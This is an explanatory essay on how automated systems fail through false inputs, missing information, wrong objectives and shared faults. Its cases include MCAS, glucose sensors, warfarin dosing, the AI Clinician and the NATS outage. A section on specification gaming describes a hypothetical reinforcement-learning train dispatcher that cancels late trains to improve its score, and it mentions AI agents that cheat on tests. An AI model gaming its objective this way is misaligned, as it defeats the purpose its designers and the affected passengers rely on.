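MCAS acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. A small vane on each side of the nose measures this angle. The original MCAS used only one vane at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). One sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Mechanics should have caught the error when they fitted the sensor, but investigators could not establish that they had tested it properly.

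Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. EAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2019), from Ethiopia's accident investigators, describes how the left angle-of-attack sensor went wrong shortly after take-off. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor showed about 15.

In both cases, the false reading started a loop:

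1. The sensor reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control column to move the stabilizer back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later the reading was still high, so MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

Each time MCAS moved the stabilizer, the movement could be as large as 2.5 degrees and took about nine seconds. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four cycles than at the start. The FAA found that repeated commands could move it so far that the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the smaller surface that the control column moves. On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. Within seconds the aircraft entered its final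 dive, according to AirInsight.

### How MCAS got so much authority

Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and limited it to moving the stabilizer about 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading could then move the stabilizer about four times as far.

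KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610, describes how Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing therefore did not have to carry out the more rigorous failure analysis required for the higher grades, and could use a single sensor.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement within seconds, correct it and, if it continued, switch off the electric motor that drives the stabilizer. KNKT concluded that this assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

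Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer without reproducing the other effects of a bad sensor. On a real flight, a false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and distorts the airspeed and altitude readings. On the Ethiopian flight, this began about ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The crew therefore had several problems at once, and none of the warnings identified the sensor as the cause.

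Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a blog post by a former Boeing engineer, argues that Boeing should have classed repeated MCAS movements as hazardous, which would have led the designers to use a second processor, already built into the flight-control computer, to monitor the first. Although the post was written with hindsight, its argument doesn't depend on it, because Boeing knew before the crashes that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

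### Could the pilots have saved the aircraft?

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But their log entries didn't mention the stick shaker or that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew had less warning.

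After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, four months later. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) summarises the argument that followed. Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone in their final report and described the dive as unrecoverable. French and American investigators agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash but criticised the report's treatment of the crew.

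The NTSB also said that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off the sensor, and that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS after the first crash. BEA (2023), the French investigation agency, wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the sensor failure and the first MCAS movement.

These criticisms matter for pilot training, but they do little to defend the original design. Birds regularly hit aircraft, so the design should have coped with the loss of one vane.

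The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Its total authority is limited, and it can activate only once until the measured angle has returned to a low value. To prevent false readings, the FAA also requires repair shops to make a final independent check for calibration errors, and it required airlines to test both sensors on every 737 MAX before the plane returned to service.

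### Glucose sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These reports alone do not establish that the sensors caused each injury or death.

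Epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings* (2025) reports that about 3 million glucose sensors in the United States were affected, and that roughly half of them had probably expired or been used by the time of the warning. At that point, the United States accounted for 57 of the 736 reports of serious injury and none of the deaths. ItsRecalled, a site that republishes recall notices, attributes the fault to a manufacturing problem that let carbon build up in the sensor.

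The FDA describes how patients can harm themselves by acting on a false glucose reading. Someone who sees a low number may eat sugar or skip insulin, and if their glucose is actually high, either makes it worse.

A closed-loop pump could fail in the same way. Suppose a patient's true glucose is steady at 200 mg/dL but the sensor keeps reporting 65. Under rules like Control-IQ's, the pump would stop background insulin and would not return to its programmed rate, because the signal would still be arriving. The FDA's notice does not attribute any injuries to pumps.

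Sensors can be wrong in either direction, so making the pump more cautious about giving insulin would not solve the problem. In 2024 Abbott recalled other Libre 3 sensors that read too high, which could lead patients to take too much insulin. *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (epocrates, 2024) reported two injuries and no deaths at the time.

The FDA advises patients to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms. The meter is a useful check because it measures glucose in a drop of blood, independently of the sensor under the skin. But high glucose can go unnoticed for hours, particularly during sleep, and one of the main attractions of a closed loop is that patients don't have to keep checking.

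### The genes that a dosing formula left out

Sometimes every input is accurate, but the system lacks a fact that would change its answer. Dosing the blood thinner warfarin is an example. Too little allows clots and too much causes bleeding, and one patient can need several times the dose of another. Some of this variation is genetic, so researchers fitted dosing formulas, which are simple learned models, to data on patients' genes, age, body size and other medicines.

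*A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial called COAG, which randomly assigned 1,015 American patients to one of two warfarin dosing formulas for their first five days of treatment. Both formulas used clinical information, and one also used two genes. The researchers measured how much of the first four weeks patients spent with their blood clotting at the intended rate.

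| Patients | Time in range with genetic formula | Time in range with clinical formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Black | 35.2% | 43.5% |
| Others | 48.8% | 46.1% |

Overall, the genetic information made no difference. But with it, Black patients, just over a quarter of the total, spent about two fewer days in range over the month. This difference is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers had planned the comparison and randomised Black patients separately. However, time in range is only an indirect measure of harm, and the trial was too small to show whether more Black patients had serious bleeding or clots.

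The likely explanation is that the formula left out some relevant genetic variants. One of the genes, CYP2C9, produces an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. The formula covered two variants, *2 and *3, that make the enzyme less active and are most common in people of European ancestry. It left out other variants with a similar effect that are more common in people of African ancestry, so it treated a patient with one of these variants as if their enzyme worked normally.

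The formula lowers the predicted dose by about a third for one copy of *3. Suppose a patient has another variant with the same effect and needs 4 mg a day. A formula that omits the variant would recommend 6 mg, which is 50% too much. Drozda and colleagues (2015) later found that formulas without these variants did overestimate doses for African American patients who carried them.

No laboratory had made an error, so looking for faulty results would not have revealed the problem. The overall result would not have revealed it either, because slightly better results for other patients offset the worse ones for Black patients.

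### Renewing a prescription without the full record

Utah's prescription renewal program also works with incomplete information. It relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, which mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. A full health record would also include laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, diagnoses and notes from hospital stays.

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considers whether the program should need this record and accepts that it could change some decisions. For example, the record might show that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which matters because some antidepressants can trigger mania. It might also show that a hospital stopped a medicine whose prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data.

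The office nevertheless recommends against making the record compulsory, for three main reasons.

- Other services often renew prescriptions with no more information. Doctors' offices approve many requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can provide an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber.
- A strict rule would reduce access. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and some existing providers can't share their records electronically.
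- The program's drug list already excludes the medicines for which the record matters most.

Critics of the pilot had objected to the missing records. The memorandum contains the best answer to the first argument made by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, but a text conversation with a chatbot provides neither safeguard. The office also concedes that a patient's history is most informative in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's only purpose.

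The 22% figure makes the argument about access look stronger than it is. Under the strict option, a patient whose record was unavailable could have a free remote appointment with one of Doctronic's clinicians instead, so the rule would exclude only patients who declined the appointment. Some people would still drop out, but probably far fewer than 22%.

The argument about the drug list is also hard to accept in full, because the office itself wants the program to release blood thinners only when current lab results are on file.

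The office recommends a compromise in which the program would encourage patients to share their record or book the free appointment, but those who declined both could still get a renewal after giving a reason. Their reasons would at least show why records are missing. The compromise seems reasonable for low-risk medicines, because running out of tablets is also dangerous. For blood thinners, the critics have the stronger case, because a reviewing physician can't see a kidney problem that appears in neither the chat nor the pharmacy data.

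### Independent sensors, plausibility checks and limits

A second sensor can reveal that something is wrong, but not which sensor is right. This is enough for MCAS, which can switch off, and for an insulin pump, which could return to its programmed rate. With three sensors, a computer can go with the majority. Extra sensors help much less if they share a fault, as two glucose sensors from the same bad batch might.

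A plausibility check compares an input with what is physically possible. An airliner's angle of attack can't jump to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, so a check on the rate of change could have rejected the Ethiopian sensor's reading. It would probably have missed the Lion Air fault, because that sensor's reading rose and fell with the real angle but was 21 degrees too high. A false glucose reading of 65 could also pass a plausibility check, because that level is plausible for someone with diabetes.

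A train that leaves one section of track must appear in the next. Metrorail's collision protection couldn't check for this because it used only the current state of each circuit and kept no record of where trains had been. In July 2009 the NTSB urged WMATA to analyse track data in real time and alert staff when a train disappeared. WMATA first had to reduce false alarms, because controllers who already received thousands of alerts a week would probably have ignored the new ones too.

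Limits on authority reduce the harm from a false input even if nobody detects it, but they have to cover the total effect. The original MCAS limited each movement but not the number of movements. Limits also work only against the danger their designers had in mind. The fatal command at Fort Totten did not exceed the 55 mph limit for that stretch of track, and a cap on extra insulin does not help a patient whose pump has wrongly stopped delivering it.

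Missing information needs a different defence, distinguishing "unknown" from "no". The warfarin formula did not do this for the variants it left out. In Utah, a doctor may have stopped a medicine even if a search finds no newer prescription. A program could escalate whenever it lacks a fact that might change the decision, such as a recent kidney test for a patient on a blood thinner. This would mean more work for physicians and longer waits for patients in the Utah pilot, where the program already escalates 28% of requests.

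## Pursuing the wrong objective

An automated system can have accurate information and working parts and still do harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective. In a rule-based system, this happens when a rule doesn't match its purpose. In a learned system, training can also lead to specification gaming, where the system scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. A mismatched rule causes harm only in situations its authors overlooked. Specification gaming is harder to anticipate, because training favours whatever raises the score, including methods nobody thought of.

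### When is an aircraft on the ground?

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found no fault in the aircraft. The plane's software delayed the braking devices because the landing did not at first meet its definition of "on the ground".

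| Device | What it does | Condition for use |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels on the wings rise, which destroys lift and presses the wheels onto the runway | Both main landing-gear struts compressed (at least 6,300 kg on each), or the wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Redirect engine thrust forwards | Both struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels | The wheels on both sides turning faster than a speed set by the brake computer |

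The conditions exist because spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash. Even on the runway, selecting reverse thrust and then deciding to take off again can be dangerous. Airbus describes an A320 whose crew did this, and the reverser on one engine stayed deployed until the end of the flight.

At Warsaw, the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal because other pilots had warned of sudden wind changes. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings still produced so much lift that the left strut did not compress for another nine seconds, during which the aircraft travelled a further 755 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers did not work, and the pilots could not override the conditions for using them. The pilots tried the wheel brakes, but these did not work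 either, and they started about four seconds later than the other devices, on a runway covered with water.

The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The investigators estimated that it needed about 310 metres more to stop. If it had slowed from the first contact at 2.1 m/s², the average rate it later achieved, it would have stopped about 200 metres before the end of the runway. This estimate is rough, because a faster aircraft may brake less well on standing water, but it suggests that the nine seconds mattered a great deal.

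The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the design of the braking systems had also affected what the crew could do. The criticism of the crew seems fair, since the tailwind was well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. But a rule that allows the brakes to operate has to work in bad landings too, because those leave the least runway.

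The investigators recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. Regulators instead required a different change, called phased lift dumping. When the pilot selects reverse thrust and only one strut is compressed, the spoilers now rise by about 10 degrees. This removes some lift, which puts more weight on the other strut and helps meet the condition for full braking.

Airbus issued instructions for the change in January 1995. The French aviation authority, DGAC, required it within 12 months in *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), and Australia's CASA followed with *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997). Both directives give the purpose as reducing braking delays in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways, though neither mentions Warsaw.

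### A dispatcher that learns to cancel trains

No learned system was involved at Warsaw. Specification gaming could arise on a railway if developers trained a dispatching program by reinforcement learning and deducted one point for each minute of delay, but counted only trains that ran. The numbers in this example are invented.

Train A is 40 minutes late and will hold up trains B and C if it runs. If the program cancels A, its passengers have to take the next train and arrive 60 minutes late.

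| Train | Passengers | Minutes late if A runs | Minutes late without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 40 | Does not count |
| B | 200 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 250 | 2 | 2 |
| **Delay in the score** | | **52** | **2** |
| **Delay to passengers, in passenger-minutes** | | **14,300** | **18,500** |

Cancelling train A cuts the counted delay by 96% but increases passengers' real delay by 29%. The program can learn to cancel late trains without a rule telling it to, because training reinforces any cancellation that raises the score. General-purpose AI agents that cheat on tests do something similar, but they have many more actions to choose from.

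A simple fix would be to count each cancelled train as 60 minutes late. Running train A would then be the better choice, at 52 points against 62 for cancelling it. But cancelling any train more than an hour late would still improve the program's score, even if that train held nobody up.

A better score would count passenger-minutes of delay, and would keep counting the passengers of a cancelled train until they arrive. This score also has a weakness. Suppose a late-evening train carries ten people, the next one leaves two hours later, and running the first would delay an express with 500 passengers by three minutes. Cancelling the train adds 10 × 120 = 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay, while running it adds 500 × 3 = 1,500. The program would therefore strand ten people for two hours to save 500 people three minutes each. It would do the same every evening on quiet lines, unless the developers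 also limited how long any one passenger could wait.

Deutsche Bahn's learned prototype has a different objective. It earns a point for each stop a train reaches, so it would lose points by leaving a train out. However, a regional train with twelve stops and a final destination can earn 13 points, while an express with two stops and a final destination can earn only three. If just one can get through, the prototype scores more by choosing the regional train, however many people are on the express.

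### Did Deutsche Bahn cancel trains to look punctual?

People can also game a score. Deutsche Bahn counts a train as on time if it arrives no more than six minutes late. Logan's *Just 56,1 percent of DB trains were punctual in July* reports that 56.1% of Deutsche Bahn's long-distance trains met that standard in July 2025. The statistics exclude cancelled trains, so if the company had cancelled ten late trains out of every hundred, the figure would have risen to about 62% (56 of 90) without any train arriving earlier.

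The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 2025 that managers had approved cancellations for this purpose. According to Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*, the magazine relied on internal memos and staff group chats. One of its examples was a Munich–Hamburg express on 16 September, which the company had cancelled, citing a last-minute staff shortage. Mario Reiß, chair of the train drivers' union GDL, called the practice an "open secret" among railway workers, according to osna.fm's *Train Punctuality*.

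Deutsche Bahn denied embellishing its data. It told NPR in a written statement that the report was based on chat messages between dispatchers, not on the data used for the statistics (*Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst*, 2025).

This answer doesn't settle the allegation, which is about why managers cancelled trains, not whether the company recorded the cancellations correctly. The allegation is plausible but unproven. A dispatcher's chat message is weak evidence of what managers intended, and the union is not a neutral witness. There can also be good reasons to cancel a very late train, such as keeping it from delaying others.

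None of the reports attributes the cancellations to software. But a dispatching program trained on the punctuality figure could learn to cancel trains in the same way, without a manager having to approve it. Deutsche Bahn also publishes a passenger punctuality figure that takes connections into account, which would be a better starting point for scoring such a program.

### Deadlocks in the simulator

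Dispatching software can also learn the wrong behavior from a simulator. Since 2018, Deutsche Bahn has used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), to train its dispatching software and evaluate the software's interventions. In the second half of 2022, DLR's *Spurplan-4* project investigated deadlocks that could occur in the simulator after the software had intervened.

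If an intervention makes it impossible for trains to keep to their planned order, the simulator has to compute what happens next, and it occasionally ended up in what DLR calls incorrect states. Schneider and colleagues point out that the cause of a deadlock can be hard to find, since a wrong routing decision may block trains much later and far away.

At least some of these deadlocks seem to have been simulator errors, so they do not show that the software was gaming its score. Such errors can still distort what the program learns. It may learn to avoid a useful intervention if simulated trains get stuck where real signallers would have freed them. If the simulator lets trains pass where real ones would block each other, it may also learn to rely on a move that fails in service.

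### The AI Clinician

Researchers can't let a program learn by trying out doses on patients, so they often train it on old records. The best-known example concerns sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they vary widely in how much they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine-learning system that recommends doses of both. The team developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital.

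- **States.** The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A computer sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar cases.
- **Actions.** There were five dose ranges for fluids and five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a positive score, and one who died earned a negative score. Total scores could range from −100 to +100.

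The researchers then estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another, and calculated which action had the highest expected reward in each state. The result is a policy, a list that assigns a dose to each state. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the states are memoryless. Two patients with the same readings could therefore get the same recommendation even if one had been improving all day and the other getting worse.

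One critique proposed rewarding short-term goals, such as adequate blood pressure, instead of survival. The researchers replied that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes worsened long-term survival. They have a good point, because a program rewarded for blood pressure could score well just by giving more vasopressor. But survival depends on much besides two drugs, so rewarding survival makes it harder to tell which doses helped.

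### Estimating the effect of doses that nobody gave

To find out whether the policy was any good without using it on patients, the researchers relied on off-policy evaluation. This means estimating the results of one policy from records of people who followed another. In its simplest form, the method gives each patient a weight:

weight = product, over all steps, of (chance that the new policy gives this dose ÷ chance that doctors gave it)

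The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Suppose a patient's record has two steps. In similar cases, doctors gave the recommended dose half the time at the first step and a fifth of the time at the second. A patient who received both recommended doses has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10. A patient who received a different dose at either step has a weight of zero.

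With more steps, very few patients are left. Records in the study had about 14 steps on average. If doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended dose at each step, independent of their other choices, only one patient in 16,384 would match at all 14, or about five of the 79,073 in the study's separate test data. Real matches aren't independent, and they are probably most common among stable patients who need little treatment, so more patients would remain but they wouldn't be representative.

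On test data from 128 other hospitals, the AI policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Such a large gap is a reason to suspect the estimate. It would mean avoiding more than half of the deaths, when researchers had failed for more than a decade to find any new treatment that reduced deaths from sepsis.

### Objections and replies

Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly what the AI Clinician recommended. Confounding could explain this. Doctors may keep raising the vasopressor dose for a patient who isn't responding, and may hold back treatment from one who is already dying. In both cases the dose differs from the recommendation and the patient is likely to die, but not because of the dose. The model can't correct for judgements that doctors didn't record.

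Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the treatments that such a policy suggests. They also found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than the doctors, an absurd result for a condition as serious as sepsis.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug policy looks good because the method discards everyone who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy can't have benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their argument rules out the most extreme form of the problem, but their explanation confirms that the method can give a harmful policy a high score.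 The AI policy may have benefited from a milder version of the same effect.

Komorowski and colleagues said they had allowed only treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237, almost a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less.

Some of the researchers' other replies are stronger. They pointed out that the critics had tested their own model rather than the original, on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. The critics had also drawn attention to a single patient, but one case cannot support much of a conclusion. The researchers conceded that four-hour steps are coarse. They described their work as a proof of concept and the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

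The researchers built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its value. If the estimates contain errors, this procedure tends to pick a version whose errors make it look better than it is. Testing the policy on records from other hospitals guards against luck, but not against a bias that both sets of records share, such as one caused by doctors everywhere treating the sickest patients differently.

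Later work brings doctors in earlier. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), for example, proposes a method for clinicians to help design such studies step by step.

### The vasopressin study

The most prominent successor, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to study the narrower question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin later. OVISS replaced the 25 actions with a yes-or-no choice every hour. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients in California and tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

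The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

The reward combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and a score for organ failure. The researchers had to choose how much each part counted, much as the designers of ACAS X had to set its penalties. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so part of the reward could favour giving vasopressin even if it saved nobody. The rule also scored better on the survival part alone, but that comparison again relied on off-policy evaluation.

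Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result more thoroughly than the AI Clinician's developers tested theirs. The result lost statistical significance when they weighted all parts of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. How sick a patient looks to an experienced doctor could plausibly have an effect of that size.

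Other specialists have been cautious. A pooled analysis of randomised trials, cited in *ABC'S of AI*, found only a 5% reduction in the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs, which could have been due to chance. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes differences in survival mainly to how sick patients are when they start the drug, rather than to exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

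The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that should help show when to add vasopressin. Each hospital switches between two strategies. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a low threshold. Under the other, they wait until the dose reaches four times that threshold. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

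This trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it does not test the learned rule. There seems to be no randomised trial yet of either the OVISS rule or the AI Clinician. The OVISS researchers say their rule needs one before doctors use it at the bedside.

### Why simulations and old records can hide the fault

Developers often test a learned system with the same score they used to train it. If the score is wrong, a system that exploits its flaws will do very well in the test. The invented dispatcher would pass any number of simulated days, because its simulator tracks trains rather than passengers and so leaves out the 300 people still on the platform after the dispatcher cancels their train.

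A more accurate simulator helps only if it is accurate for the decisions the new system makes. To check their model, the AI Clinician's developers simulated 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' usual treatment. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. This agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts what would happen under a different treatment, which was its purpose.

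Past records are also weaker evidence about unusual conditions, even for written rules. The A320 that crashed at Warsaw had completed more than 6,700 flights. Those landings were good evidence that its definition of "on the ground" worked in ordinary conditions, but poor evidence that it would work in a fast, banked landing on a flooded runway.

Developers are more likely to find a wrong objective if they also measure something they did not train the system on, and investigate any large change in the system's behaviour. For the dispatcher, the number of cancelled trains would probably be enough. For a sepsis policy, a jump from 31% to 87% of patients on a drug is a similar warning sign, although it could also mean doctors have been giving the drug too rarely. More analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle the question, because they contain too few patients who received the drug as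 the policy recommends.

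## Faults that backups and checks share

Engineers add a second computer in case the first breaks down, and a check to catch wrong outputs. Neither helps if it fails for the same reason as the first computer. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts, or many installations, at once.

The train and aircraft systems in this section are rule-based. The heart-risk calculator uses a formula that researchers fitted to data, but its fault was in the ordinary code around the formula. The end of the section covers learned models.

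### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a safety function has two channels, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. These shared failures alone have a probability of

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

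The other 95% of failures still coincide by chance about once in 1.1 million demands, which barely changes the total. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as first calculated.

| Channels | All fail, no shared causes | All fail, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in a million | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 20,000 |

A third channel adds almost no protection if the shared cause disables all three. Cutting the fraction of failures that have a shared cause from 5% to 1% helps much more, because two channels would then fail together only about once in 90,000 demands.

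The shared fraction is hard to measure because joint failures are rare, so engineers often have to estimate it from the design. The estimate is easy for coding errors when both channels run the same program on the same input, because the channels then share all of these errors.

### The speed limits that vanished in Wales

On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, drivers see temporary speed limits on a screen in the cab, because there are no signs for them beside the track. In October 2017 the line had seven such limits, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

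The computer that sends trains their movement authorities (permission to run to a stated point) held these limits in memory that a restart erased. A separate server kept a copy and had to send the limits again after every restart. The computer restarted 10 to 12 times a year because its programmers had made it restart whenever it met certain conflicts, a response that was fail-safe in itself.

The computer restarted at about 23:10 on 19 October. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), from Britain's rail accident investigators, explains what went wrong:

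1. One part of the server's program had stopped, so the server did not send the limits.
2. The same part also updated the signallers' display, and only when something changed. The display therefore kept showing the limits from before the restart, marked with green flags as if they were in force.
3. The signallers compared the display with a printed list, as their instructions required. The two matched, so they let trains run again.

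The next morning, three trains ran along the line without the limits, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth train ran at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Its driver reported the fault, and no accident followed. If someone at a crossing could see 200 metres of track, they would have 24 seconds to get across before a train at 30 km/h reached them, but nine seconds if it was travelling at 80 km/h.

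The server monitored its links to the display and to the main computer every half second. Both links were working, but nothing monitored the part of the program between them. An error message probably appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said digital railways need to detect their own failures and alert the people who need to know.

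The safety case depended on the signallers' check. Speed supervision had to meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest, but the server met only level 2, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers to make up the difference. For this to work, the display needed a data path that a fault in the upload couldn't affect. Without one, even a careful signaller would have approved the wrong data.

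RAIB could not be certain why the program had stopped, because staff deleted the database and overwrote some logs while restoring the service. The most likely cause is a corrupted database entry. In laboratory tests, such an entry could stop the same part of the program and reproduce the failure.

### Why the safety assessors missed it

Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain developed the software. The requirements stated that the display must always show the current limits, but not that its data must travel by a separate path. The Spanish team probably did not know that the safety case depended on that separate path. The hazard analysis identified a wrong display as a danger, but the test meant to cover it did not check what would happen if part of the program stopped.

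Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, came close to finding the gap. The server software was based on a product for a French high-speed line, and the assessor raised an objection, in its most serious category, that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that SNCF, the French state railway, had not asked for a safety case for the product, and sent SNCF's review of the whole French system instead. The assessor accepted the reply and closed the objection.

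Before the French system opened, engineers moved its temporary speed limits into memory that survives a restart, because French signallers had no terminal on which to check the limits. The change also happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers checked the display.

Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the documents. RAIB thinks Network Rail should have noticed the missing requirement but probably lacked the experience to examine the details rigorously. It also hadn't asked its review groups or the assessor to examine the server's specifications critically. The reviews had a weakness much like the display's, because the assessor relied on SNCF's review of a different project and Network Rail relied partly on the assessor.

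RAIB reports that staff later began using a separate data logger to verify the limits after each restart. This gave them the independent check that the original design lacked.

### Two places called DVL

The backup for the UK's flight-plan software was a copy of the main system, so it shared the main system's faults. On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving one valid flight plan. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the UK aviation regulator appointed, traces the failure to two places identified by the same code.

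The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It had the airline's original route and a version to which a European system had added waypoints.

1. The software found the entry point, APSOV.
2. It looked for an exit point in the longer version and tried SITET and then ETRAT. It rejected both because neither was in the original route.
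3. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original route did contain DVL, so the software accepted it. But there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The software calculated from a flight plan that an aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it wouldn't send bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself.

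The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have helped if a component had burnt out but could not protect against an error in the software. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the designers should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary system.

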